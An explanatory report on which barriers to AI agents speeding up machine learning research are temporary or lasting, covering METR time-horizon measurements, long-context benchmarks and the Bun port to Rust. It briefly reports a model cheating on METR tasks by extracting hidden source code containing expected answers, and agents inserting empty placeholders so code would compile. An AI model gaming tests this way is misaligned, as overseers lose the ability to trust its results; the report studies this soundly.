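# Which barriers to AI assistance in machine learning research are temporary, and which may last

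## What makes a barrier to AI help in machine learning research temporary or lasting?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Research in the field is mostly experimental. Researchers change how a program learns, train it, and measure whether the result is better. Since 2025, AI agents have taken on a growing share of this work. An agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools such as a terminal, files and a web browser. Its scaffold is the software that gives it those tools and a memory, and runs it in a loop.

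Agents help with some parts of research far more than with others. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Its models were improving much less than eight times as fast. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that they were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check the estimate closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

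Code output is not the same as model progress, and Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Still, faster coding clearly does not speed up research by the same amount. The speedup from AI is the time a piece of work takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Some of the barriers that limit this speedup are already shrinking, while others may remain even when the models are much better.

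### One project, from question to next step

Suppose a researcher suspects that a small language model learns more from the same text if training starts with short documents and moves on to long ones.

Research starts with deciding which question is worth the effort. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers about their daily work, and six stressed the importance of early planning, though it seems to take little time. The barrier at this stage is research taste, meaning skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from their results. An agent without it may pick a dull question, and no error message will reveal the mistake.

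The next step is to write code that sorts the documents and changes how the training program reads them, without accidentally changing anything else. Owen's interviewees all described engineering and debugging as time-consuming, and one estimated about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex method. An agent can get stuck here when the project's code is longer than its context window, the amount of text (counted in tokens, or word fragments) that a model can process at once. The agent can also write a program that runs without errors but measures the wrong thing. A person then has to check the work, and if checking is slow, it can use up the time the agent saved.

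Launching the runs takes chips, a place in the queue and permission. One of Owen's interviewees kept a spreadsheet of training jobs by hand. Another pointed out that problems with large computing clusters rarely appear in research papers, so models have little to learn from. Experiment compute, the computing power used for research experiments rather than final training runs or serving users, is another barrier at this stage. So is access, since a company may not let an agent start expensive jobs on its own.

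The researcher then waits for the model to train, and an AI agent that thinks faster would have to wait just as long. A toy model may train over lunch, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that the largest training runs can take three months or more.

When the runs end, the new method comes out slightly ahead. The gain could be real or due to luck, and it could vanish in a larger model. It takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved the model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this delay among the real-world bottlenecks that tests of agents leave out. The researcher must then decide whether to repeat the experiment at a larger size, try a different ordering or drop the idea. That decision again requires taste, as well as memory of what the researcher learned from earlier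 attempts. These steps rarely happen in such a neat order. As Owen describes it, a bug or an odd result can set off a small investigation within the larger one, with its own guesses and runs.

### Three tests

A barrier that limits how much AI speeds up research is temporary if it shrinks as models, training, tools or company rules change. It is lasting if it would remain even with an AI agent that was as skilled as the best human researcher and worked instantly. Three tests help tell the two apart.

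The perfect-agent test follows directly from the definition. We imagine an ideal agent and identify what it would still have to wait for. Bugs and small context windows disappear, but a training run takes as long as before. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) put a similar test to five researchers at leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine every employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each with the same skills and thinking 30 times faster, a 900-fold increase in thinking labour. They concluded that compute for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck.

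*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* accepts that machine learning is empirical and that somebody has to run the experiments, but argues that thinking can substitute for computing more easily in AI research than economists' estimates from other fields would suggest. A team with unlimited time to think might design experiments that yield more information per run. So a barrier that remains under the perfect-agent test can still be smaller for a better agent.

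This test works badly for research taste. The test is to imagine an agent as skilled as the best human researcher, and such an agent would already have taste. People disagree about whether any training method will give an agent that skill, and the test can't settle that question.

A useful way to judge whether a barrier will last is to check whether it has shrunk over successive models. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative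 than the 52-times figure itself.

*Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research* tests a series of models, beginning with Google's PaLM 2, on reproducing one old paper about evolving 3D shapes, for which the original code ran to about 500 lines. Newer models need only a short instruction and a link, and can debug in the background. They still struggle to install CLIP (the model that scores how well each shape matches a text), follow wrong leads, and judge the finished shapes poorly by eye. *Revisiting bottlenecks* expects all of these problems to be solved within the year. It makes an exception for coming up with a simple, neat idea in the first place, which is also harder to test.

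There is less evidence of progress in research judgment. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a detour and had models propose the next step. Its best model's proposal beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments, where the human's choice had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is an improvement on one narrow measure, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce the ability to choose which problems to work on.

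The remaining test is whether people can rearrange the work to avoid the limit. A researcher who faces two-day runs can start ten of them together, or work on something else in the meantime. For training runs that last months, Chan and colleagues mention repeatedly improving one existing model through post-training (further training after the main run) instead of training a new one, though they add that nobody knows how far this approach can go. Rearrangement fails where one experiment depends on the result of another. Rearranging work also depends on tools for dividing it up and putting it back together, such as software that coordinates a team of agents. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls these tools parallelization technology. They improve too, so a sequence that nobody can split up today may be easier to split next year.

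### Durable on what hardware, and for how long

A durable barrier need not be permanent. If chips become twice as fast, a two-day run takes one day, even if agents don't improve. A claim that a barrier is durable therefore means little unless it specifies a level of hardware and a period. METR's report on Anthropic contains a claim of this kind. According to Infobae, METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. METR also said that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work and that it had no confidence in the conclusion.

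Rules set by companies or governments are hard to classify as temporary or lasting, because they last as long as someone chooses to keep them. If a company requires a person to approve every large run, even a perfect agent would have to wait for that approval, but management could drop the rule at any time without any technical progress. The track record is a poor guide to how long such rules will last, because a company may tighten them precisely when its models become more capable. Governments could add further rules. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limits on how much capabilities may rise within a given period, and isolated networks for certain uses of automated research systems.

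### A constant penalty or a slower trend

How soon a shrinking barrier stops mattering depends on how agents fall short. They may do worse on the harder kind of work but improve at it as fast as they do at easier work, which is a constant penalty, or they may improve at it more slowly.

The difference is easiest to see with the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that this horizon had been growing exponentially, with a doubling time of roughly seven months. If the doubling time is D and some difficulty divides the horizon by k, the delay is

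D × log₂(k)

and it stays the same however far ahead the target lies. With a longer doubling time, the gap widens at every doubling.

How soon AI reaches a given horizon can depend more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 model had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of one working month (167 hours). At a doubling time of 218 days, that would take 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would add only 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8. Those numbers are now out of date, as Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months in June 2026. At that pace, halving the starting horizon would add four months, and changing the doubling time would still have the larger effect.

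Requiring higher reliability seems to shorten the tasks agents can do by a roughly constant factor. In the 2025 data, the horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter than at 50%, but the two doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 and 207 days respectively. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) expresses this gap as a delay of about two doublings between agents succeeding at a task half the time and succeeding 80% of the time. That delay was 14 months on the 2025 trend, and would be about eight months if the horizon doubled every four months.

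The same study found a similar pattern for messiness, meaning features that separate real work from tidy test tasks, such as unclear goals, missing feedback or irreversible steps. Agents did worse on messier tasks of equal length, but on tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier group. However, none of the tasks scored above 8 on the study's 16-point messiness scale, and Kwa and colleagues would rate writing a good research paper between 9 and 15. Whether the penalty for messiness stays constant at that level is an open question.

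### Why one fast step is not enough

Even a barrier that falls completely may change less than one would expect. The reason is a piece of arithmetic from parallel computing, Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the original working time s times faster and leaves everything else alone, the speedup of the whole is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In a hypothetical 20-week project, coding takes 40% of the time, waiting for runs takes 35%, and deciding what to do takes 25%. An agent then makes the coding 10 times faster.

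| Part of the project | Without AI | With coding 10 times faster | Share of the new total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 weeks | 0.8 weeks | 6% |
| Waiting for runs | 7 weeks | 7 weeks | 55% |
| Deciding | 5 weeks | 5 weeks | 39% |
| Total | 20 weeks | 12.8 weeks | 100% |

The whole project goes only 1.56 times faster. Even if coding took no time, 12 weeks would remain, so the maximum speedup, 1/(1 − p), is about 1.67. To exceed that, an agent has to shorten the time spent waiting or deciding. As each barrier is removed, the remaining ones account for a larger share of the project's time. At Anthropic, human review of code became a new bottleneck once engineers were producing much more of it.

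Amdahl's law is easy to misuse. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies it to AI in chip design, shows that speeding up a fifth of the work 20-fold makes the whole process only 1.235 times as fast, but adds that the relevant share changes once agents also speed up specification, debugging or checking. The formula also assumes that tasks happen one after another, which isn't always true in practice. A researcher may write the next experiment while the last one runs, and if the coding then gets faster, more of the run time is spent waiting.

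Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, uses the same algebra to argue that the lasting barrier is the need for human judgment. In this model, some fraction of the decisions in any task are new to the agent, and a person has to make them. Better agents lower the human effort per decision, but a task twice as long still takes twice the human effort unless the human part falls to zero. Liang concedes that this result is built into the assumptions, and treats waiting on physical processes as a separate, additional limit.

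Liang thinks the assumption most likely to fail is that agents do not learn during a task. In March 2026, agents could add to their context window as they worked, but could not change their weights. If an agent did learn on the job, so that the fraction of unfamiliar decisions halved whenever the time spent doubled, the human effort needed to specify the work would grow only with the logarithm of the task's length. The five weeks of deciding in the invented project would then be a contingent barrier too.

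## Do long context and large codebases still hold agents back?

An agent has to get almost all its information about a private or recent project from the text in its context window. This causes three problems in a large repository (the store of a project's code and its history). The code may be too long for the window. Even when it fits, models miss or misread more as the text gets longer. And some of the information an agent needs isn't in any file, because only the maintainers know it. These problems have different remedies and have not shrunk at the same pace.

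### A slowdown in early 2025

The best-known evidence that large codebases hold AI back is a randomised trial at METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, in open-source projects they already worked on. Each developer described a task before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

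Tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) later reported a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for this slowdown. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The repositories averaged 1.1 million lines of code and were about ten years old, and the developers had worked on them for five years on average. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was the size and complexity of the code. Developers reported that the tools edited unrelated parts of it and failed on very long files. Another was unwritten knowledge. One developer described a strange-looking line that had to stay because of an old data format, which was information the model did not have. The other three causes were the developers' familiarity with the code, the unreliability of the tools (developers accepted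 fewer than 44% of the suggestions) and over-optimism, which may have kept people using AI when it was slowing them down.

The evidence that large repositories hold AI back is weaker than it looks, because the trial did not compare large repositories with small ones. It consists of developers' comments and a comparison with earlier experiments in which AI helped people on small, new projects. Becker and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative.

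METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. The speedups in the last column below are calculated from the changes in time.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| From August 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
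| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

METR considers the newer figures unreliable, mainly because of who took part and what they submitted. More developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their tasks without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20 hours. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. In addition, people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but it calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger.

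The two experiments cannot show whether repository size caused the early 2025 slowdown. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. If size were the main obstacle, they should have gained more from AI than the returning developers, but they seem to have gained less. The confidence intervals overlap so much that this difference could easily be chance. The early 2025 result is now out of date, and nobody has repeated the measurement cleanly.

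### How well models read a full window

By spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all had context windows of one million tokens, and Kimi-K2.6 had one of 256,000, according to a table in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026). Assuming roughly ten tokens per line of code, a million-token window holds about 100,000 lines, and a typical repository from METR's trial is eleven times that long.

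A model that accepts a million tokens may not use them well. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of eight lengths, from 8,000 tokens to a million. It averaged each model's scores over the lengths up to 128,000 tokens, then again over all the lengths, with more weight on the longer stretches. Including the longer inputs lowered the overall score by 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5%, while GLM-4.7 without its reasoning mode lost 60.5%. Part of the average loss came from small context windows. When an input was too long for a model's window, the test cut out the middle, so the model lost points for text it never received.

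The loss also depends on the task. GPT-5.2's score fell from 88 to 47 points at finding particular passages in a long text (retrieval), but stayed at about 98 at learning from examples in its input. For many models, code understanding fell less than retrieval did. This is encouraging for work on large repositories, although the code tests only start at 32,000 tokens, which may make the fall look slightly smaller. GPT-5.5 also shows signs of progress over GPT-5.2. It ranked third with or without the longest inputs, while GPT-5.2 dropped from fourth to eighth when they were included.

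How well models handle long inputs depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the length of the text. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, did well on inputs of 128,000 tokens when the questions were fairly easy, but every model's performance collapsed when the questions got harder. A good score on a simple search through a long text is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason about many distant parts of it together, as a change to a large program may require.

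Some models have trouble well before their context windows are full. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens and made least use of evidence in the middle of the text. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points. With longer inputs, most models more often made up answers about things the documents never mentioned. A coding agent will usually get an error message if it invents a function in this way, but not if it misremembers which dataset an earlier experiment used.

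Giving the model less to read can help. *FronTalk* (2026) tested models on long conversations about building web pages, which often passed 100,000 tokens. Claude 4 Sonnet did worse in the later turns. It improved when the testers limited its context, even to 10,000 tokens, but still did much worse than when it got a task in a single turn. Forgetting was a separate problem that also affected GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handled long contexts fairly well. These models are old now, but most agent tools still keep the context window as empty as they can.

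### Working with most of the project out of view

The simplest remedy is to search the code instead of reading all of it. The agent looks at a list of files, searches for a function's name, opens the few files that mention it and edits those. An ordinary search program does the exact matching, so the model doesn't have to find one passage among thousands of similar ones, the task on which long inputs reduce its performance most. One developer in METR's trial discovered a testing function in their own repository this way. Search helps much less when the agent doesn't know what to look for, and it can't find a rule that nobody wrote down.

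A long job also fills the window with the agent's own history of commands, error messages and earlier attempts. To free up space, the scaffold can have the model summarise this history and carry on from the summary, but the model has to guess which details will matter later. For example, it may leave out the exact settings of a failed run, which it might need if the same failure comes back the next day.

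Keeping notes in files avoids some of this loss, because an agent can reopen them when it needs the details. Several agents can also share the files, so one can continue where another stopped. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, built a system called AiScientist around this idea. A coordinating agent sees only short summaries and an index of the project's files. It hands work to specialist agents that read papers, set priorities, write code or run experiments. Each specialist starts from the index, opens the files it needs, and writes its results back. Agents can add to the logs of experiments and failures but not overwrite them. When plans and reports change, the system keeps the older versions.

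To measure how much the files contribute, Chen and colleagues removed the file system but kept the team of agents, using GLM-5 as the model. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine learning papers from scratch, the average score dropped from 33.73 to 27.32. On MLE-Bench Lite, a set of competition-style machine learning tasks, the share of runs earning a medal dropped from 81.82% to 50%.

Without the files, agents still handed in valid entries and won about as many bronze medals as before, but they won far fewer silver and gold ones. They could get a first version working but had trouble improving it. On PaperBench, their better runs also needed more coding and experimenting than their worse ones, which suggests that agents were repeating work whose results they had lost. The size of the PaperBench effect is uncertain because grading one full round cost about $832 and Chen and colleagues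 could not repeat it often. All the runs lasted at most 24 hours on a single GPU, so they show that written records matter within a day, whereas a research project can last months.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) points out that an agent in a new session sees only the parts of earlier sessions that its memory system saved and then retrieved, so information can be lost at either step. Tests of simple recall miss much of the difficulty. *MemoryArena* (2026) gave agents tasks in which later parts depend on what they learned in earlier ones, such as a series of web searches or a chain of formal reasoning. Agents that score close to the maximum on LoCoMo, an older test of remembering long conversations, did poorly on these tasks.

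Long-term memory can help agents improve over repeated attempts. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026) tests agents on phone apps. Agent-S2, which has long-term memory, solved 50% of the single-app tasks on the first attempt and 78.6% within three attempts. On four-app tasks, its success rate rose from 10% to 30%. Extra attempts alone would raise these rates somewhat, but most agents without a memory system hardly improved after the first. Phone apps are very different from research code, though, and 30% is still low.

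### Half a million lines in eleven days

The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, is the most striking case of agents working on a codebase far larger than their context window. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the size of the original as 535,496 lines in 1,448 files, not counting comments. The work took 11 days from start to merge. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the result, but much of his account can be checked.

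Sumner does not give the code's token count. At the assumed ten tokens per line, the sizes compare with a one-million-token window as follows.

| | Lines | Estimated tokens | Share of a 1M-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Bun file | 370 | 3,700 | 0.4% |
| All of Bun's Zig code | 535,496 | 5.4 million | 5.4 windows |
| Average repository in METR's 2025 trial | 1.1 million | 11 million | 11 windows |

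At 8 tokens per line, the Zig code would come to 4.3 million tokens, and at 15 it would come to 8 million. Either way, no agent could have fit the whole program in its context window. But a single file leaves plenty of room in the window for its translation and for instructions.

Sumner first talked with Claude for about three hours about how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. Agents then went through the code and recorded, for every field of every data structure, how long the program needs to keep it in memory. The Zig code had left much of this unstated. Other agents checked the entries, and Sumner read over them. He tried the method on three files before starting on the rest.

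Sharing files caused problems within minutes. One agent ran a command that set aside everybody's unfinished changes, another brought them back, and a third deleted them. Sumner banned those commands and divided the work among four copies of the repository, with 16 agents in each. For each piece of code, one agent wrote it, two looked for mistakes, and another fixed them. The reviewers saw the changed code but none of the writer's reasoning.

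Once all the files existed in Rust, the compiler, which turns code into a form a computer can run, reported about 16,000 errors by Sumner's count (The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* has about 1,600). Agents worked through the errors one part of the program at a time. Some put empty placeholders in place of functions that would not compile, until Sumner changed the instructions. The agents then worked through the failing tests, and two days after the first full test run, the number of test files with failures had dropped from 972 to 23.

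Because the context window was small, the agents had to reread a lot of text. They took in about 78 billion tokens, including text reread from a cache, which is roughly 14,500 times the estimated length of the original code. This would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, but nobody ran that comparison.

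The result works well enough to use. Willison (2026), a programmer, found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which fits Sumner's statement that the tool now runs on the new version. Users and developers have found 19 new bugs, all of which the team has fixed. One bug arose because no agent followed up on a note left in a file. An agent had put in a stand-in value of 64 where the original had 2,048, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real number. All the tests passed, but large projects hit the lower limit and crashed.

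### Why changing a research codebase is harder

Bun was close to an ideal case. *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains why such ports suit agents. The work divides into thousands of files that agents can translate at the same time. The old code serves as a complete specification. A test suite can check the result without human review, and each failed test becomes the next job on the list. Bun's tests, which made over a million individual checks, were also written in TypeScript rather than Zig or Rust, so the same tests could check both the old version and the new one.

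Projects without such tests can sometimes create them. When Mike Krieger, who co-leads a product group at Anthropic, moved a Python program to TypeScript, he ran seven realistic scenarios through both versions and treated every difference as a bug. This still requires an old version whose behaviour is taken as correct.

A researcher usually changes code to get a different result. In the invented project from the previous section, a model trains on short documents before long ones. Tests can confirm that the new code still loads every document exactly once, but they can't check the final accuracy, because the experiment is being run to find out what it is. If the new code also accidentally changes the mix of topics in the first week of training, the program still runs normally and produces a plausible number. An agent porting Bun would have had a failing test to work from, but here someone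 has to suspect that the number is wrong before they can look for the mistake.

Research also offers less existing code to translate. A port keeps the old structure, so an agent can work mostly from one file and a guide. A new training method may change the data loading, the model and the evaluation together, and the agent has to understand how they interact. This is closer to the hard questions in PredicateLongBench than to translating a 370-line file. The port shows that an agent can handle a codebase five times longer than its context window when the work is split into small pieces that can each be checked reliably. It is much weaker evidence about changes that don't divide up this way.

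### What better models would not fix

The size of the context window is mostly no longer a barrier in itself. Agents can get around it with search, files and teams of agents, and the extra tokens this uses cost less as prices fall. Accuracy over long inputs still limits agents on hard tasks, but it meets the criteria for a contingent barrier: it varies enormously between models, some models now lose little over very long inputs, and better tools reduce how much a model has to read. The leading models from American companies in these tests date from April 2026 or earlier, so the newest ones may already do better.

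Better models help less with unwritten knowledge. An agent as skilled as the best human researcher would still not know why a group abandoned a certain learning rate two years ago if nobody wrote down the reason. It could repeat the experiment, which takes computing power and time, or ask someone who remembers. This part of the barrier is durable by the definition used here, but people can shrink it by rearranging the work. In Bun's case, a few hours of conversation covered a good deal of the unwritten knowledge, though Sumner had written the first version himself and agents could recover much of the rest from the code.

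In a research group, the same knowledge may be spread across a dozen people, some of whom have left, and much of it concerns failed experiments that left no trace in the code. Agents that log every run could leave a better record than most human teams do, at least for future work. They would also need permission to read the group's messages and documents, which depends on company rules. Whether such a record stays usable for months still needs testing. AiScientist kept its records for a day, and the Bun port lasted 11 days, with an engineer watching and correcting the process for most of that time.

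## How far can the growth in agents' task length be extrapolated to messy research?

Eleven days of work by dozens of agents on Bun is hard to compare with eleven days of a researcher's time. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by measuring tasks by how long they take skilled humans. It has grown regularly since 2019, but the trend may not extend to research projects lasting months. Nearly all the tasks behind it are self-contained, with a clear goal and an automatic score, and research tasks rarely have these features.

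### How METR measures a horizon

The tasks in the original study by Kwa and colleagues came from three collections. HCAST has software, machine learning and security problems that take a person between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench has seven machine learning problems, rated at eight hours each, such as making a training script faster without changing what it does. The third has one-step questions that take a few seconds, which METR needed to measure models as old as GPT-2.

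Professionals with about five years' experience on average did most of the longer tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where METR had no successful attempt, a researcher estimated the length. Agents then try each task several times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

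Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. The horizon for any other success rate p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of roughly 0.6. With that slope, the model should succeed at about 70% of three-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks.

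The smooth curve doesn't show how much an agent's results vary between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The readings, and where they stop

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The first three rows below come from that release. The other three are later values that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* copied from METR's data file in October 2026.

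| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours |

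The estimated doubling time depends on the trend line's start date. In the January release, it was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR calculated these figures before finding that a penalty term in its curve fitting had made all the curves slightly too shallow, which raised the estimated horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. The correction in March 2026 cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR (2026), so the corrected doubling times are probably a little longer.

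The same analysis shows how much the newest horizon estimates depend on the choice of curve. Agents sometimes fail very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve. If every attempt at a task under 15 minutes had succeeded, the fitted 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 would drop from 12 hours to 9, even though the model would have done better. Its 80% horizon would almost double. The tenfold gap between the two horizons may therefore come partly from the choice of curve, so it is weak evidence that reliability is falling behind.

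By the spring of 2026, METR had too few hard tasks to measure the most capable agents reliably. None of its 228 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and The Decoder counts only five that take 16 hours or more. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June, caused a different problem. It cheated more often than any public model METR had run with the same scaffold. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts:

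| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It believed from other test scores that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

In November 2026, METR published newer results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When models had to design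 new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Sixteen kinds of mess

Kwa and colleagues had already tried to measure how messy their 2025 tasks were. Two contractors and a researcher checked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 features that might make real work harder for agents. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has. The last column checks the invented project on training with short documents first against the same list.

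| Feature | A task has it if | Document-order project |
|---|---|---|
| Real-life source | It comes from or resembles real work, and nobody has simplified it | Yes |
| Limited resource | It uses up something the agent can't easily replace | Yes |
| Hard to reset | The agent can't easily get back to the starting state | No |
| Irreversible mistakes | A weaker but qualified person could well do lasting damage in the first half | Depends |
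| Changing environment | Things that matter change even if the agent does nothing | Depends |
| Unclear causes | It is hard to tell whether the agent's own action had an effect | Yes |
| Human scoring | A program can't do all the grading | Yes |
| Unstated purpose | A result can fit the instructions and still be useless, and graders check for this | Yes |
| Unstated scoring | The agent has to guess how graders weigh its goals | Yes |
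| Opponents | Other agents or programs exploit weak play | No |
| No answer check | The agent has no ready way to test its answer | Yes |
| Real-time coordination | The agent works with others live, or runs several processes at once | Depends |
| Self-modification | The agent has to change itself or build itself a tool | No |
| Self-improvement | The agent has to become lastingly better at many tasks | No |
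| Information seeking | The agent has to find out things it could not know beforehand | Yes |
| Novel situation | An unusual constraint or feature causes much of the difficulty | Depends |

By this rough count, the project scores between 8 and 12. It would use up a fixed allowance of computing power, and it would be unclear at first whether a better result came from the new order or from luck. So a small study with one clear question would be at least as messy as any task in METR's 2025 suite, where scores averaged 3.2 and did not go above 8.

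On tasks of equal length, success rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point of messiness. In the same data, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which implies a slope (β) of about 0.86 for the logistic curve. On that curve, a fall from 50% to 42% success corresponds to a horizon about a third shorter. Writing a good research paper scores 9 to 15 points for messiness, which is 6 to 12 more than the average task in the suite. If the effect continued at the same strength, the horizon for such work would be about 1/9 to 1/90 of the published one.

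This is a guess at the size of the penalty, since it extends the relationship well beyond the tasks METR tested. Messiness accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in success that task length didn't explain. METR chose the messiness features partly because it had seen agents struggle with them, so they may matter less for later models.

Success rates improved about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, but that comparison covers nothing after May 2025 and no task with a messiness score above 8.

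### Other kinds of work

Comparing fields can also show whether agents improve more slowly where their horizons are much shorter. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks, using 2025 data. Horizons for software, competition mathematics and science questions ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, so computer use was about two years behind and did not seem to be falling further back.

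Tesla's self-driving system improved more slowly than agents did on software tasks, with its task length doubling about every 20 months. METR used a different method to measure it, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that the pace in software need not carry over to every kind of work.

No field showed growth that was clearly slower than exponential, but METR cautioned that benchmarks are usually cheap to run and score, and that people tend to build them in areas where they expect progress soon. METR could not tell from the study whether the length of tasks agents can complete in real work differs from the length on benchmarks by a constant factor or grows at a different rate.

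### From sixteen hours to a month

Suppose the frontier task length was 16 hours in May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview. A working month of 167 hours is 10.4 times longer, or 3.4 doublings. Growth to that length would take about 10 months if task length doubles every 89 days, 13.5 months if it doubles every four months, and 22 months if it doubles every 196 days. Agents would then reach month-long tasks between March 2027 and March 2028.

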